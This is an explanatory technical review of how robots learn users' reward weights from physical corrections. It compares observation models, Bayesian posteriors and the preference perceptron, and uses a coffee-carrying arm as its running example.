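# Learning a robot's reward weights from human corrections: single estimates and full uncertainty

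## What a robot tries to learn from being corrected

Robots that learn from corrections infer what a user wants from the changes the user makes to their motion. The robot starts a task, the person pushes the arm or edits the planned path, and the robot revises its estimate of the person's preferences before continuing. These methods are a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals or rewards from their behaviour, and they developed from maximum margin planning and coactive learning. Most keep a single best estimate of the preferences, but a few keep a probability distribution, which also records how uncertain the estimate is. The distribution takes more computation, so it is worth using only when it would lead the robot to act differently.

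Losey and O'Malley (2018) illustrate the problem in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to its user. A laptop and a table lie near the route. The robot can already avoid obstacles, but it has no information on whether this user minds coffee passing over the laptop, the table, or both. The arm moves toward the laptop, and the user pushes it away.

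### The reward and its weights

A trajectory is the sequence of positions the robot moves through in doing the task. A feature is a measurable property of the motion, such as how close the cup passes to the laptop, and the feature count Φ is the total of each feature along the trajectory. The reward weights θ are numbers saying how much the person likes or dislikes each feature, positive for liking and negative for disliking. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding up gives the reward of the trajectory:

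R = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Suppose the user's weights are −1 on path length and −2 on closeness to the laptop. The comparison below gives invented feature counts for three routes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each route's reward under two possible weights on passing over the table.

| Route | Length | Laptop | Table | Reward, table weight +0.2 | Reward, table weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
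| Straight over the laptop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.06 | −2.30 |
| Detour across the table | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.78 | −1.50 |
| Wide detour around both | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A user with the weight +0.2, perhaps because spills on the table are easy to wipe up, does best with the route across it, while a user with the weight −1 does best with the long way round. They want different motions even though they agree about the laptop.

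This set-up makes the strong assumption that the person and the robot both have the list of features and only the person knows the weights. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that robots will meet tasks whose features nobody programmed, and they train a neural network to represent the reward instead of using a weighted sum. The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, though, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the motion. Each weight also has a meaning that a person can check.

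Only the direction of the weight vector matters, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Multiplying all three weights by ten makes every reward in the table ten times larger but doesn't change the order of the routes. Researchers therefore need a convention to fix the scale. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, hold the weight on path length (a feature they call "velocity") constant and learn the other weights relative to it. If the path-length weight is −1, a laptop weight of −2 means that one unit of closeness to the laptop is as bad as two extra units of path. Shi and Knox instead require the weight vector to have magnitude one, which, unlike fixing the path-length weight, doesn't assume that the user cares about short paths. Under either convention, a problem with three features has two unknowns, and a problem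 with two features has one.

### One round of the loop

The robot may start with a weight on path length and zero weight on every other feature. Losey and colleagues begin their simulations this way, so the simulated robot plans a straight line from start to goal. In the coffee task, the straight line passes over the laptop.

The arm follows its plan under impedance control, which makes it behave like a spring and damper centred on the planned path, so a person can push it aside and feel it push back. The user pushes the cup away from the laptop. The push acts at one moment, but the user presumably wants to change more of the path than that, so the software spreads the push smoothly along the rest of the path while keeping the two ends in place. The robot treats the bent path as the trajectory the user intended and compares its feature counts with those of the planned path. It raises the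 weights of features that the push increased and lowers the weights of those it reduced. The planner then searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under the new weights, and the process repeats.

The push changes the weights as well as the path, so it can alter how the arm moves around a second obstacle it has not reached yet. Losey and colleagues recompute the path from the original start to the goal, even though the arm is already past the first part. If they planned from wherever the person had just pushed the arm, it would always be exactly on its desired path and would never resist, so the person could not feel what the robot was about to do.

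These rounds repeat many times while the robot carries an object once. Losey and O'Malley use a slower version. The robot proposes a complete trajectory, the person improves it, and the laptop, the table and the arm's starting position may change before the next proposal.

### What makes a push a correction

Robot controllers traditionally treat human contact as a disturbance. The arm yields for safety, then returns to its original plan once the person lets go. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the reward.

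The researchers tested the idea with ten participants and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup and started with the wrong objective. In one task it tilted the cup, in another it held the cup too high above the table, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Each participant worked both with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that yielded to them and then went back to its plan. With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing, and got motions closer to the target. They also rated it far higher on understanding what they wanted (5.10 against 1.70 on a seven-point scale), though not on predictability. The researchers chose the target motions and showed them to the participants, so the experiment did not test how the robot learns from people who are unsure what they want. Every task also had exactly one unknown weight. In the laptop task, for example, the table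 was not among the features, so a push away from the laptop could not be mistaken for a correction about the table.

A correction also differs from a demonstration, which Mehta and Losey define as guiding the passive robot through the whole task. A correction changes a stretch of a motion that the robot is carrying out by itself. A demonstration is usually taken to show roughly the best motion the person could give, but a correction supports only the weaker claim that the new motion is better than the old one. Someone who moves the cup ten centimetres away from the laptop may have preferred thirty. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treats each of 876 corrections by 120 people as showing that the corrected motion is preferable to the original, without assuming that it is ideal.

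A correction is, in a sense, a choice between two motions, but the robot doesn't supply the options, as it does when it shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. A person with a hand on the arm can push it in any direction, and the directions they didn't choose may also carry information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, classify feedback by the set of options the person chose from: two motions for a comparison, every possible trajectory for a demonstration, and every possible displacement of the arm for a correction. This set affects what the robot can learn. In their small example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, a demonstration is evidence that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have chosen a trajectory that ended elsewhere, but a correction is not, because every available correction ends at the goal.

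### From a push to a probability distribution

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn such evidence into beliefs about the weights. The prior is the probability distribution over the weights before the push. The likelihood is the probability that a person with given weights would have made that push, and it comes from the observation model, which is the robot's assumption about how people correct. The posterior is the distribution after the push:

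P(θ | push) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to make the probabilities add up to one. A push that is equally probable whatever the person's weights is a disturbance rather than a correction. Its likelihood is flat, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing from it.

As an example, consider only the reward weight on the table, and suppose it is either +0.2 or −1, with prior probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose also that a user with the weight +0.2 would make the observed push with probability 0.2, and a user with the weight −1 would make it with probability 0.4. Multiplying each prior probability by the corresponding probability of the push gives 0.15 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 for +0.2 and 0.4 for −1.

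The maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP estimate, is the value where the posterior is highest, here +0.2. The posterior mean is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.28

The two estimates therefore have opposite signs, +0.2 and −0.28. No user in this example has a weight of −0.28, which averages a more probable mild liking and a less probable strong dislike. In the table of routes, this difference changes the plan. With a weight of +0.2 the arm goes across the table, but with −0.28 the reward for that route falls to about −1.07, slightly below the −1.00 for the wide detour, so the arm takes the detour. This is a constructed case, and in many others the two estimates are close together.

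Neither number includes a measure of its likely error. For a single weight, the variance provides one: the average squared distance from the mean. In the example it is about 0.35, so a typical error is about 0.59, which is large next to a mean of −0.28. With several weights, we need the covariance matrix P. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the weights, and its off-diagonal entries show how errors in different weights are related. If either dislike of the laptop or dislike of the table could explain a push, overestimating one weight tends to go with underestimating the other, so the entry for that pair is negative.

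Bajcsy and colleagues formulated the full Bayesian problem but kept only the MAP estimate of the weights. The weights are continuous and the observation model is not Gaussian, so the full posterior is difficult to keep updating while a person is holding the robot's arm.

### What the push leaves open about the table

In the coffee task, the laptop sits close to the table, so the push that moved the cup away from the laptop also moved it away from the table. A robot that keeps only the most probable weights will avoid both, even though the user may have been happy for the cup to cross the table. Losey and O'Malley explain that a robot that also tracked its uncertainty would be confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

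If the push lowered both feature counts by the same amount and the prior treated the two weights alike, the posterior must be equally uncertain about both weights. The robot can be more confident about the laptop weight only if the push changed the laptop count much more, an earlier correction provided information about the laptop, or the prior already made it likely that people want to protect their laptops. In the simulations where the robot understands one feature better than the other, Losey and O'Malley set the difference by hand by giving the table weight a larger initial uncertainty.

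Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) reproduce this ambiguity in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They observe that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and that the person could have meant any of these. They placed a cup beside a laptop and trained four models on robot motions meant to teach avoidance of the laptop. All four models learned to penalize the area around the initial positions of the laptop and the cup instead of closeness to the laptop itself. When the researchers kept the robot's motion the same and moved the laptop, one of the four learned something close to the intended feature. The experiment differs from the coffee problem because the researchers generated the training motions themselves and the models had to learn a new feature rather than the weight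 on a known one. In both cases, however, the motions did not distinguish between two explanations.

More data will not always determine the user's weights. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For example, if a hundred pushes each lower the laptop and table counts in the same proportion, the robot could learn how much the user dislikes the two together but not how much the user dislikes each one. The robot still has to plan its next route, so it needs either a single value for the table weight or a way to plan with several.

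## What a correction says about the person's reward

A robot's observation model determines how much it can learn about the table from a push away from the laptop. Researchers have used three main observation models, which this section calls the improvement model, the effort model and the noisy-optimum model. In the formulas below, ξ_r is the trajectory the robot planned and ξ_h is the trajectory after the person's correction.

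### Three observation models

The improvement model assumes only that the person made the motion better. Losey and O'Malley write this as an inequality:

θ·Φ(ξ_h) > θ·Φ(ξ_r)

Suppose a push lengthens the coffee route by 0.1, lowers the laptop count by 0.4 and lowers the table count by 0.1. With the path-length weight fixed at −1, the inequality becomes

4θ_laptop + θ_table < −1

This excludes a user who cares about neither object, because that user would have no reason to make the route longer. It allows a user who dislikes only the laptop route (weights −2 and 0) or only the table route (weights 0 and −2).

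The inequality divides the space of weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. If the prior gives every set of weights the same probability as its opposite, that side held half of the probability. Later corrections can rule out more of the space. The inequality does not distinguish between the weights that remain, so the simplest posterior is the prior with the excluded part removed. A single slip of the hand that makes the motion worse can therefore permanently exclude the true weights.

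The effort model of Losey and colleagues replaces the sharp boundary with probabilities and takes into account that pushing a robot is work:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Z(θ)

Corrections with a higher reward are more probable, large changes are less probable, and the constant λ sets how strongly effort counts against a correction. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every correction the person could have made, so that the probabilities sum to one. Under this model, people tend to stop pushing before the motion is ideal. Scaling up all the weights makes no difference to planning, but here it describes a person who corrects more precisely and is less deterred by effort.

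Z(θ) is hard to compute because every possible trajectory contributes to it. Losey and colleagues approximate it by expanding the exponent around the robot's planned trajectory, which gives

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The effort term no longer affects learning, because it is the same for every θ. The remaining term, the gain in reward, keeps growing as the weights grow in the direction of the feature change, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. The approximation in effect treats the planned trajectory as the most probable "correction" whatever the person's weights are, which is right only for weights under which the robot's plan was already the best.

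The noisy-optimum model, which Losey and O'Malley use in their own learning method, makes a stronger assumption:

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ)) + n

Here ξ*(θ) is the best trajectory for a person with weights θ, and n is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The model assumes that the person aims for this trajectory and misses by a random amount, perhaps because an arm with many joints is difficult to guide. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that this is like treating corrections as noisy optimal demonstrations, although they begin the paper by saying that a correction only has to improve the motion. The assumption suits their method, a Kalman filter, which requires each observation to be a predictable quantity plus noise.

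### The same push under each model

A simplified coffee task shows how much the models can differ. Let d be the cup's sideways distance in units of 10 cm. The user pushes the cup 10 cm away from the laptop, so d = 1. Suppose that moving the cup out by d lowers the laptop count by d and lengthens the path by d². If the path-length weight is −1 and the laptop weight is −w, a push of d changes the reward by wd − d². The reward is highest at d = w/2, the distance the user would like best.

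Under the improvement model, the gain w − 1 must be positive, so w is above 1. Under the noisy-optimum model, the best-supported value is w = 2, which makes the ideal distance exactly 10 cm. Under the effort model with λ = 2, the exponent is wd − 3d², so the most probable push is d = w/6 and the best-supported value is w = 6.

| Observation model | Values of w that the push supports | Distance the user would like best |
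|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Anything above 1 | More than 5 cm |
| Noisy optimum | About 2 | About 10 cm |
| Effort, computed exactly | About 6 | About 30 cm |
| Effort, approximated | The larger the better | Depends on the prior |

The numbers are invented, but in general a robot that assumes the person stopped early will infer a stronger preference than one that assumes the person reached the ideal. Repeated corrections reduce the difference. If the user's ideal is 30 cm and the robot adopts each corrected path unchanged, the effort model predicts that the user's next pushes will take the cup to about 17 cm and then 21 cm. The noisy-optimum model therefore does the most harm when the person corrects the robot only once.

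The models also differ in how they treat features that a push leaves unchanged. If the table count stays the same, it drops out of the improvement inequality and the approximated effort model, so under either one the robot learns nothing about the table weight. Under the noisy-optimum model, the unchanged count is evidence that the robot's current table count is about right. Some features cannot change at all when a person pushes the arm. Ngui and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a cup kept away from a laptop when both are on the table. Moving the arm doesn't alter the distance between them, so no push can express the preference under any observation model.

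Two users can also make the same push for different reasons. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering correction that might mean the driver wants to avoid a construction zone, change lanes or stay close to puddles. The method keeps the approximated effort model for the steering and treats what the driver says as a second observation. A language model identifies which features the driver is talking about, and the method puts a narrow prior on the weights of all other features, so they hardly change. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone.

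QuickLAP computes a Gaussian posterior over the weights after each intervention. But the width of the prior for the next intervention depends only on which features the driver mentions, so the uncertainty does not shrink as corrections accumulate.

### From one moment to a whole trajectory

All three models compare complete trajectories, but the robot measures a force at one moment. Losey and colleagues first define a model that works with the force directly. It makes a push more probable the better its long-run result, assuming that the robot behaves optimally from then on. Computing that result requires solving a planning problem for every candidate set of weights, which is too slow while someone is holding the arm. They therefore convert the push into an intended trajectory first:

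ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

U is a list with the person's force at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force along the path, and the constant μ sets the size of the change. The formula comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), which used it to alter the robot's future path without estimating any reward. In the paper's experiments, adding this deformation to impedance control reduced people's effort and improved the movement.

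Suppose a path has five waypoints between a fixed start and end, and a push moves the middle one by 10 cm. One common choice of A, the velocity norm, penalizes changes in velocity. Its matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side, and the five waypoints move by 3.3, 6.7, 10, 6.7 and 3.3 cm. If A is instead the identity matrix, which gives ordinary Euclidean distance, only the middle waypoint moves, so the cup has to jerk out and back.

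The waypoints move a total of 30 cm under the velocity norm and 10 cm under the Euclidean norm. A feature that changes in proportion to this displacement therefore changes three times as much under the velocity norm, so the robot draws a stronger conclusion from the same push.

Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, treat this choice as an assumption about what people intend. In their version, the person moves one waypoint to a new position. The robot then looks for the trajectory that passes through the new position, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original:

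minimize ½‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²_A

The subscript means that the difference is measured using A. The solution again uses A⁻¹ to spread the correction. Besides the Euclidean and velocity norms, they tried a Gaussian kernel whose width controls how far the correction spreads.

The simulated user knew the best trajectory and always corrected the waypoint furthest from it. Spreading the correction widely led to lower costs in scenes with few objects, but narrow corrections worked better in cluttered scenes, because wide ones also changed the path near objects unrelated to the error.

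Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 students to teach an arm to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student made up to five corrections with the Euclidean norm and up to five with the velocity norm. The velocity norm gave lower costs, clearly in one of the two environments and only marginally in the other. The students also rated its extrapolated trajectories as closer to what they had in mind, though this was partly a path they had just seen, because they had been shown the optimal trajectory beforehand.

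Zhang and Dragan regard the need to commit to one norm as the method's biggest limitation. It is also a problem for a robot that keeps a full posterior over the weights. The robot treats all of ξ_h as an observation even though it guessed most of it from one point, so its covariance omits the uncertainty about the rest of the person's intended path. In the coffee task, a wide deformation that starts at the laptop can lower the table count further along the route. The robot will then treat that drop as evidence about the table, although the person never touched that part of the path.

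### Reading several corrections together

When a person corrects a robot several times, most methods multiply the likelihoods of the corrections. This assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the weights and the robot's trajectory are known, earlier corrections give no further information about the next one. The assumption fails when a person has to make one thing worse to fix another. For example, a user may tilt the cup while pushing it away from the laptop, then straighten it with a second push. Taken alone, the first push looks like evidence that the user doesn't mind a tilted cup.

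Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, study a stronger version of the problem. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong place, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. The researchers score a sequence of K corrections by what they call its accumulated evidence:

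D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) θ·Φ(ξ_t) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

Here ξ_t is the trajectory after correction t, and a_t is the force the person applied. The first sum includes the rewards of the intermediate trajectories as well as the last one, and α controls how much the earlier ones count. The second sum penalizes effort. For each candidate set of weights, the method compares this score with the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have reached. If the person wants the bag to keep its shape, even the best sequence distorts it a little, so a brief squeeze is only weak evidence against that preference. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the researchers compute it in advance for each candidate.

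They compared their method with one that treats the corrections as independent and one that uses only the final trajectory. Nine people corrected the two arms, with five episodes each, and the robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates.

| Method | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final trajectory only | 53% |
| Independent corrections | 31% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the independent method did no better than chance. All three methods keep a probability distribution over the candidates, but this did not make up for a poor observation model. Under the independent method, the probability of the correct weights sometimes started high and fell as more corrections arrived.

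In an online experiment, 15 people used arrow keys to correct simulated robots. With two robots, learning from the whole sequence of corrections was again the most accurate. With a single robot, the final trajectory worked about as well, because people could correct nearly everything before the end. In both experiments, the researchers told participants which preferences to convey, and the correct weights were always among the candidates. A robot considering a continuous range of weights would have to do the advance computation for many more candidates.

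### What the timing of a correction adds

The models so far assume that a push has occurred and leave out the time before it, when the person watched the robot and let it continue. If a user lets the cup cross part of the table and intervenes only as it nears the laptop, the delay is some evidence that moving the cup over the table is acceptable.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer where the person wants an object to go. It used data from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it placed shapes into matching holes, with 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections in total. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed motions that the researchers had planned, some of which were deliberately wrong.

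The researchers first trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction relative to the goal. They compared it with the same network using only one feature, a measure of optimality based on the Boltzmann model of human choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely. The effort model has the same exponential form. The seven-feature network predicted interventions more accurately, which suggests that people react to more than a loss of optimality. But the optimality measure used only path length, so the result does not rule out Boltzmann models with a richer reward.

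They then used the network to infer the goal. For each candidate goal position, the network gives the probability that a person with that goal would have intervened at the observed moment, and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a distribution over goals. The researchers compared inference from timing alone, from location alone, and from both together. The location version used where the person first grasped the arm and how they began to move it.

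For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, combining timing and location was more accurate than using either alone. When the researchers also included corrections that began even later, location alone was more accurate than the combination. Timing also gave no benefit once the robot could detect where the person let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal. Timing is therefore mainly useful for guessing the goal before a correction is finished.

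Wang and Fitzgerald later used data from the same experiment to learn a value function, which scores each state of the robot's motion. They used 876 corrections, all of which began within the first 90% of the motion. Their method turns each correction into pairs of states or trajectories in which one should score higher than the other. This is a softened version of the improvement model, because the probability of a preference rises smoothly with the difference in score.

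Some pairs compare the corrected motion with the one the robot had planned, either as whole trajectories or at 30 matching points. Others use the motion before the intervention, on the assumption that its value either fell steadily until the person stepped in or rose to a peak and then fell. The study tested how well each version inferred the goal and forecast how soon a person would intervene. For the goal, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred distribution and a target distribution centred on the true goal, which is zero when the two are identical.

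| Pairs used for training | Error in inferred goal (divergence) | Error in forecast time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, whole trajectories | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned motion, 30 matching points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls steadily before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises, then falls before the intervention | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point comparison was the best of these for finding the goal, and the assumption of a steady fall was the best for forecasting. A combination of the two had significantly lower errors on both tasks than the baseline, which was adapted from MILE, an earlier method that models when people intervene and what they do next. The combination was not significantly better than the best single version on either task. It also remained accurate on participants whose corrections were not in the training data.

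The training procedure used the true goals as well as the corrections, so the small errors are only limited evidence of how well a robot can learn from corrections alone. The table gives the results for neural networks. A value function that was a weighted sum of the features was much worse at finding the goal, with a divergence of 1.574 for the point-by-point pairs. Those features described the arm's movement and its progress towards the goal, so a weighted sum might still work for closeness to a laptop or a table.

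Both studies produce a probability distribution over goal positions, not reward weights. In the later study, training produces a single value function from each set of pairs, and the method converts that function's scores into probabilities for the possible goals. A narrow distribution means that the value function strongly favours one goal. The distribution does not measure uncertainty in the value function itself, so it could be narrow even if a different sample of corrections would have produced a different value function.

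## Learning a single best estimate of the weights

Most robots that learn from corrections keep one set of weights and revise it with the same short formula:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This update is called the preference perceptron, and the constant α sets its step size. Suppose the path-length weight stays fixed at −1, the laptop and table weights start at 0, and α is 3. A push that lowers the laptop count by 0.4 and the table count by 0.2 changes the laptop weight to −1.2 and the table weight to −0.6.

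Researchers first arrived at the formula without using probabilities. Losey and colleagues later derived it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, and their derivation shows which step discards the uncertainty about the weights.

### From demonstrated paths to improved ones

The formula goes back to work on outdoor robots. Such a robot plans its route over a map that assigns a cost to every location, and engineers often set these costs by hand from features such as slope and vegetation. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned the costs from routes that an expert had chosen. They looked for weights under which the expert's route beats every alternative by a margin:

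θ·Φ(ξ_expert) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)

L(ξ) measures how much the alternative ξ differs from the expert's route, for example by counting the locations that only the alternative visits. The more a route differs from the expert's, the larger the margin by which it must score worse. At each step, the planner finds the route with the highest value of θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ) under the current weights. The learner then moves the weights by a multiple of the difference in feature counts between the expert's route and this one, and shrinks all the weights slightly. Without L and the shrinking, this is the preference perceptron.

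Ratliff and colleagues mention that an expert could correct the robot's suggested route instead of supplying a complete one. Their method treats either route as the right one, even if the expert's correction stops short of the distance they prefer.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) removed this requirement. In coactive learning, a system proposes something, the user returns something better, and the system updates its weights with the perceptron formula. One application was web search, where a user who clicks on lower results has in effect corrected the ranking. Using recorded searches by 16 students, five judges found that moving the clicked pages to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and made it worse for about 10%.

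### What the guarantee covers

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the system's average regret, the reward it loses per round by proposing something other than the best option. The proof requires each correction to recover at least a fraction κ of that loss:

R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r) ≥ κ(R(ξ*) − R(ξ_r)) − s

Here R is the reward under the person's true weights θ*, and ξ* is the best trajectory. The slack s ≥ 0 allows for corrections that fall short of the fraction κ. Shivaswamy and Joachims write this fraction as α and call such feedback α-informative, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the step size. In the coffee task, the user who doesn't mind the table gets a reward of −2.06 from the straight route and −0.78 from the best one, a difference of 1.28. A push that raises the reward by 0.32 recovers a quarter of that difference, so κ is 0.25.

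If the system starts with all weights at zero, its average regret after T rounds satisfies

average regret ≤ 2B‖θ*‖ / (κ√T) + (s₁ + … + s_T) / (κT)

where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the true weight vector and B is the greatest possible length of a vector of feature counts.

The proof starts from the fact that the robot proposed ξ_r because it had the highest reward under the current weights, so the correction ξ_h cannot have a higher one. Each update therefore adds a vector at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the current weights, and after T updates with a step size of 1, the weight vector has length at most 2B√T. Its dot product with the true weights grows in each round by exactly the true improvement, R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r). Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, the total improvement is at most 2B√T‖θ*‖. Apart from the slack, each improvement is at least κ times that round's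 regret, which gives the bound.

The robot doesn't need the value of κ. If the condition on corrections holds only on average over the person's choices, the same bound applies to the expected regret. But the bound is weak for short interactions, because the regret in a single round can never exceed 2B‖θ*‖. Even without slack, the bound falls below this maximum only once κ√T exceeds 1, which takes more than 16 corrections when κ is 0.25. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof uses a case in which every round depends on a weight that no earlier round depended on, so a robot with three fixed features may well do better.

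The guarantee also covers only lost reward, not the accuracy of the weights. If the laptop and table counts always rise and fall together, a robot can plan well without separating the two weights, and the bound doesn't measure how wrong its table weight might be. Consistent bias is also a problem, because if a user always accidentally pulls the cup towards their own body, the average slack, and with it the second term of the bound, may never shrink.

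### Kitchens and checkouts

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the preference perceptron to robot arms that move groceries at a checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to household tasks. The robots label objects with properties such as fragile, liquid or electronic, and learn weights for pairs of properties. Feedback about carrying water past a laptop therefore also affects how the robot carries water past other electronic devices.

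Users could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or correct a single waypoint by moving the arm or editing the path in a simulator. To compare methods, the researchers had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. Each score below is the expert rating of the robot's first choice divided by the rating of the best trajectory available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
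|---|---|---|
| Path planning without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences programmed by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Online maximum margin planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The online version of maximum margin planning retrained on all earlier feedback and treated each improved trajectory as the best possible one, so contradictory examples built up as it received more feedback. The result supports the weaker assumption that people provide improved trajectories, not necessarily the best ones, although the size of the gap varied. In household tasks that mainly concerned the carried object, such as pouring, maximum margin planning scored 0.83 and the perceptron 0.93.

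Five people then trained a robot on ten checkout tasks until they were satisfied. Training took about five and a half minutes per task, with roughly three choices from the list and two physical corrections. The users saw a complete proposal before each correction, so the robot could calculate between rounds and had much more time than a robot that learns while someone is holding its arm.

### Deriving the update from a decision problem

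Losey and colleagues begin with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, in this case the weights θ. The robot knows the position and velocity of its arm, and it treats the person's pushes as observations about θ. It keeps a belief b(θ), a probability distribution over the weights. An ideal robot would use this belief to choose every action, and it might even move in a way that prompts an informative push.

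This problem is too large to solve exactly in the time available. For an arm with seven joints and a reward with three features, the state has 17 dimensions. Losey and colleagues cite a recent solver that could not exactly solve a problem with a four-dimensional state within a second. They therefore simplify the problem in several steps.

They start with the QMDP approximation, which assumes that the robot will learn θ exactly at the next time step. The value of an action is then its average value over the belief:

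Q(x, u, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u, θ) dθ

where x is the state of the arm and u is the robot's action. This separates acting from learning. A robot that expects to know θ in a moment has no reason to act in order to find it out, so it never explores. It also plans as if nobody will push it, which Losey and colleagues consider desirable because the robot should not rely on human help. The belief survives this step, since the average still includes every possible set of weights.

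The next step replaces the belief with its most probable value, the MAP estimate. In the earlier table-weight example, the robot keeps only +0.2 and discards the 0.4 probability that the weight is −1.

The remaining steps make the MAP estimate quick to compute. The robot converts each push into an intended trajectory and treats the pushes as conditionally independent, so their log-likelihoods add. For each push it uses the approximated effort model, in which Laplace's method replaces the normalizer Z(θ) with a Gaussian integral centred on the planned trajectory. The integral contributes a factor that depends on how sharply the reward curves around that trajectory. Losey and colleagues omit this factor, which causes little error if the effort penalty is much larger than the curvature. The likelihood then depends on θ only through exp(θ·ΔΦ), where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) is the change in feature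 counts.

Losey and colleagues combine this with a Gaussian prior that is centred on the starting weights θ₀ and has variance α for every weight. After t corrections, the logarithm of the posterior is

θ·(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦ_t) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α + constant

Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives the MAP estimate, θ₀ + α(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦ_t). Each new correction adds αΔΦ to the previous estimate, which is the preference perceptron update. The step size α is the variance of the prior, so a robot that starts out less sure of the weights takes larger steps.

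### Where the uncertainty disappears

The method deliberately keeps only the MAP estimate, and keeping the whole distribution in the last formula would add almost no information. The logarithm of that distribution is a quadratic term from the prior plus a linear term from the corrections. Adding a linear term to a quadratic moves the peak without changing the width, so after any number of corrections the posterior is still a Gaussian with covariance αI, where I is the identity matrix. Losey and colleagues do not calculate this covariance, but it follows from their equations.

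A robot with this posterior would be as unsure about the laptop weight after fifty pushes away from the laptop as it was before the first. It would also be equally unsure about the laptop and table weights, even if no push had changed the table count. The off-diagonal entries would stay at zero, so the posterior would not show that dislike of either object could explain the same push. A Gaussian's mean is also its peak, so the MAP estimate and the posterior mean would always be equal, unlike in the example of the table weight.

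In the exact effort model, the normalizer Z(θ) narrows the posterior. The second derivative of log Z(θ) is the covariance of the feature counts over all the corrections the person might have made. If the person could easily have changed the laptop count by very different amounts, the amount they chose is informative, and the posterior narrows in that direction. Laplace's method, as Losey and colleagues apply it, replaces log Z(θ) with θ·Φ(ξ_r) plus a constant. This is linear in θ, so its second derivative is zero and the normalizer no longer narrows the posterior.

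We can calculate the variance of the laptop weight exactly for the sideways push used earlier to compare the observation models. Let the weight be −w, let λ be 2, and give w a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance stays at 1 under the approximation, but under the exact effort model each push adds one sixth to the reciprocal of the variance, so the variance falls to 0.5 after six pushes and to 0.17 after thirty.

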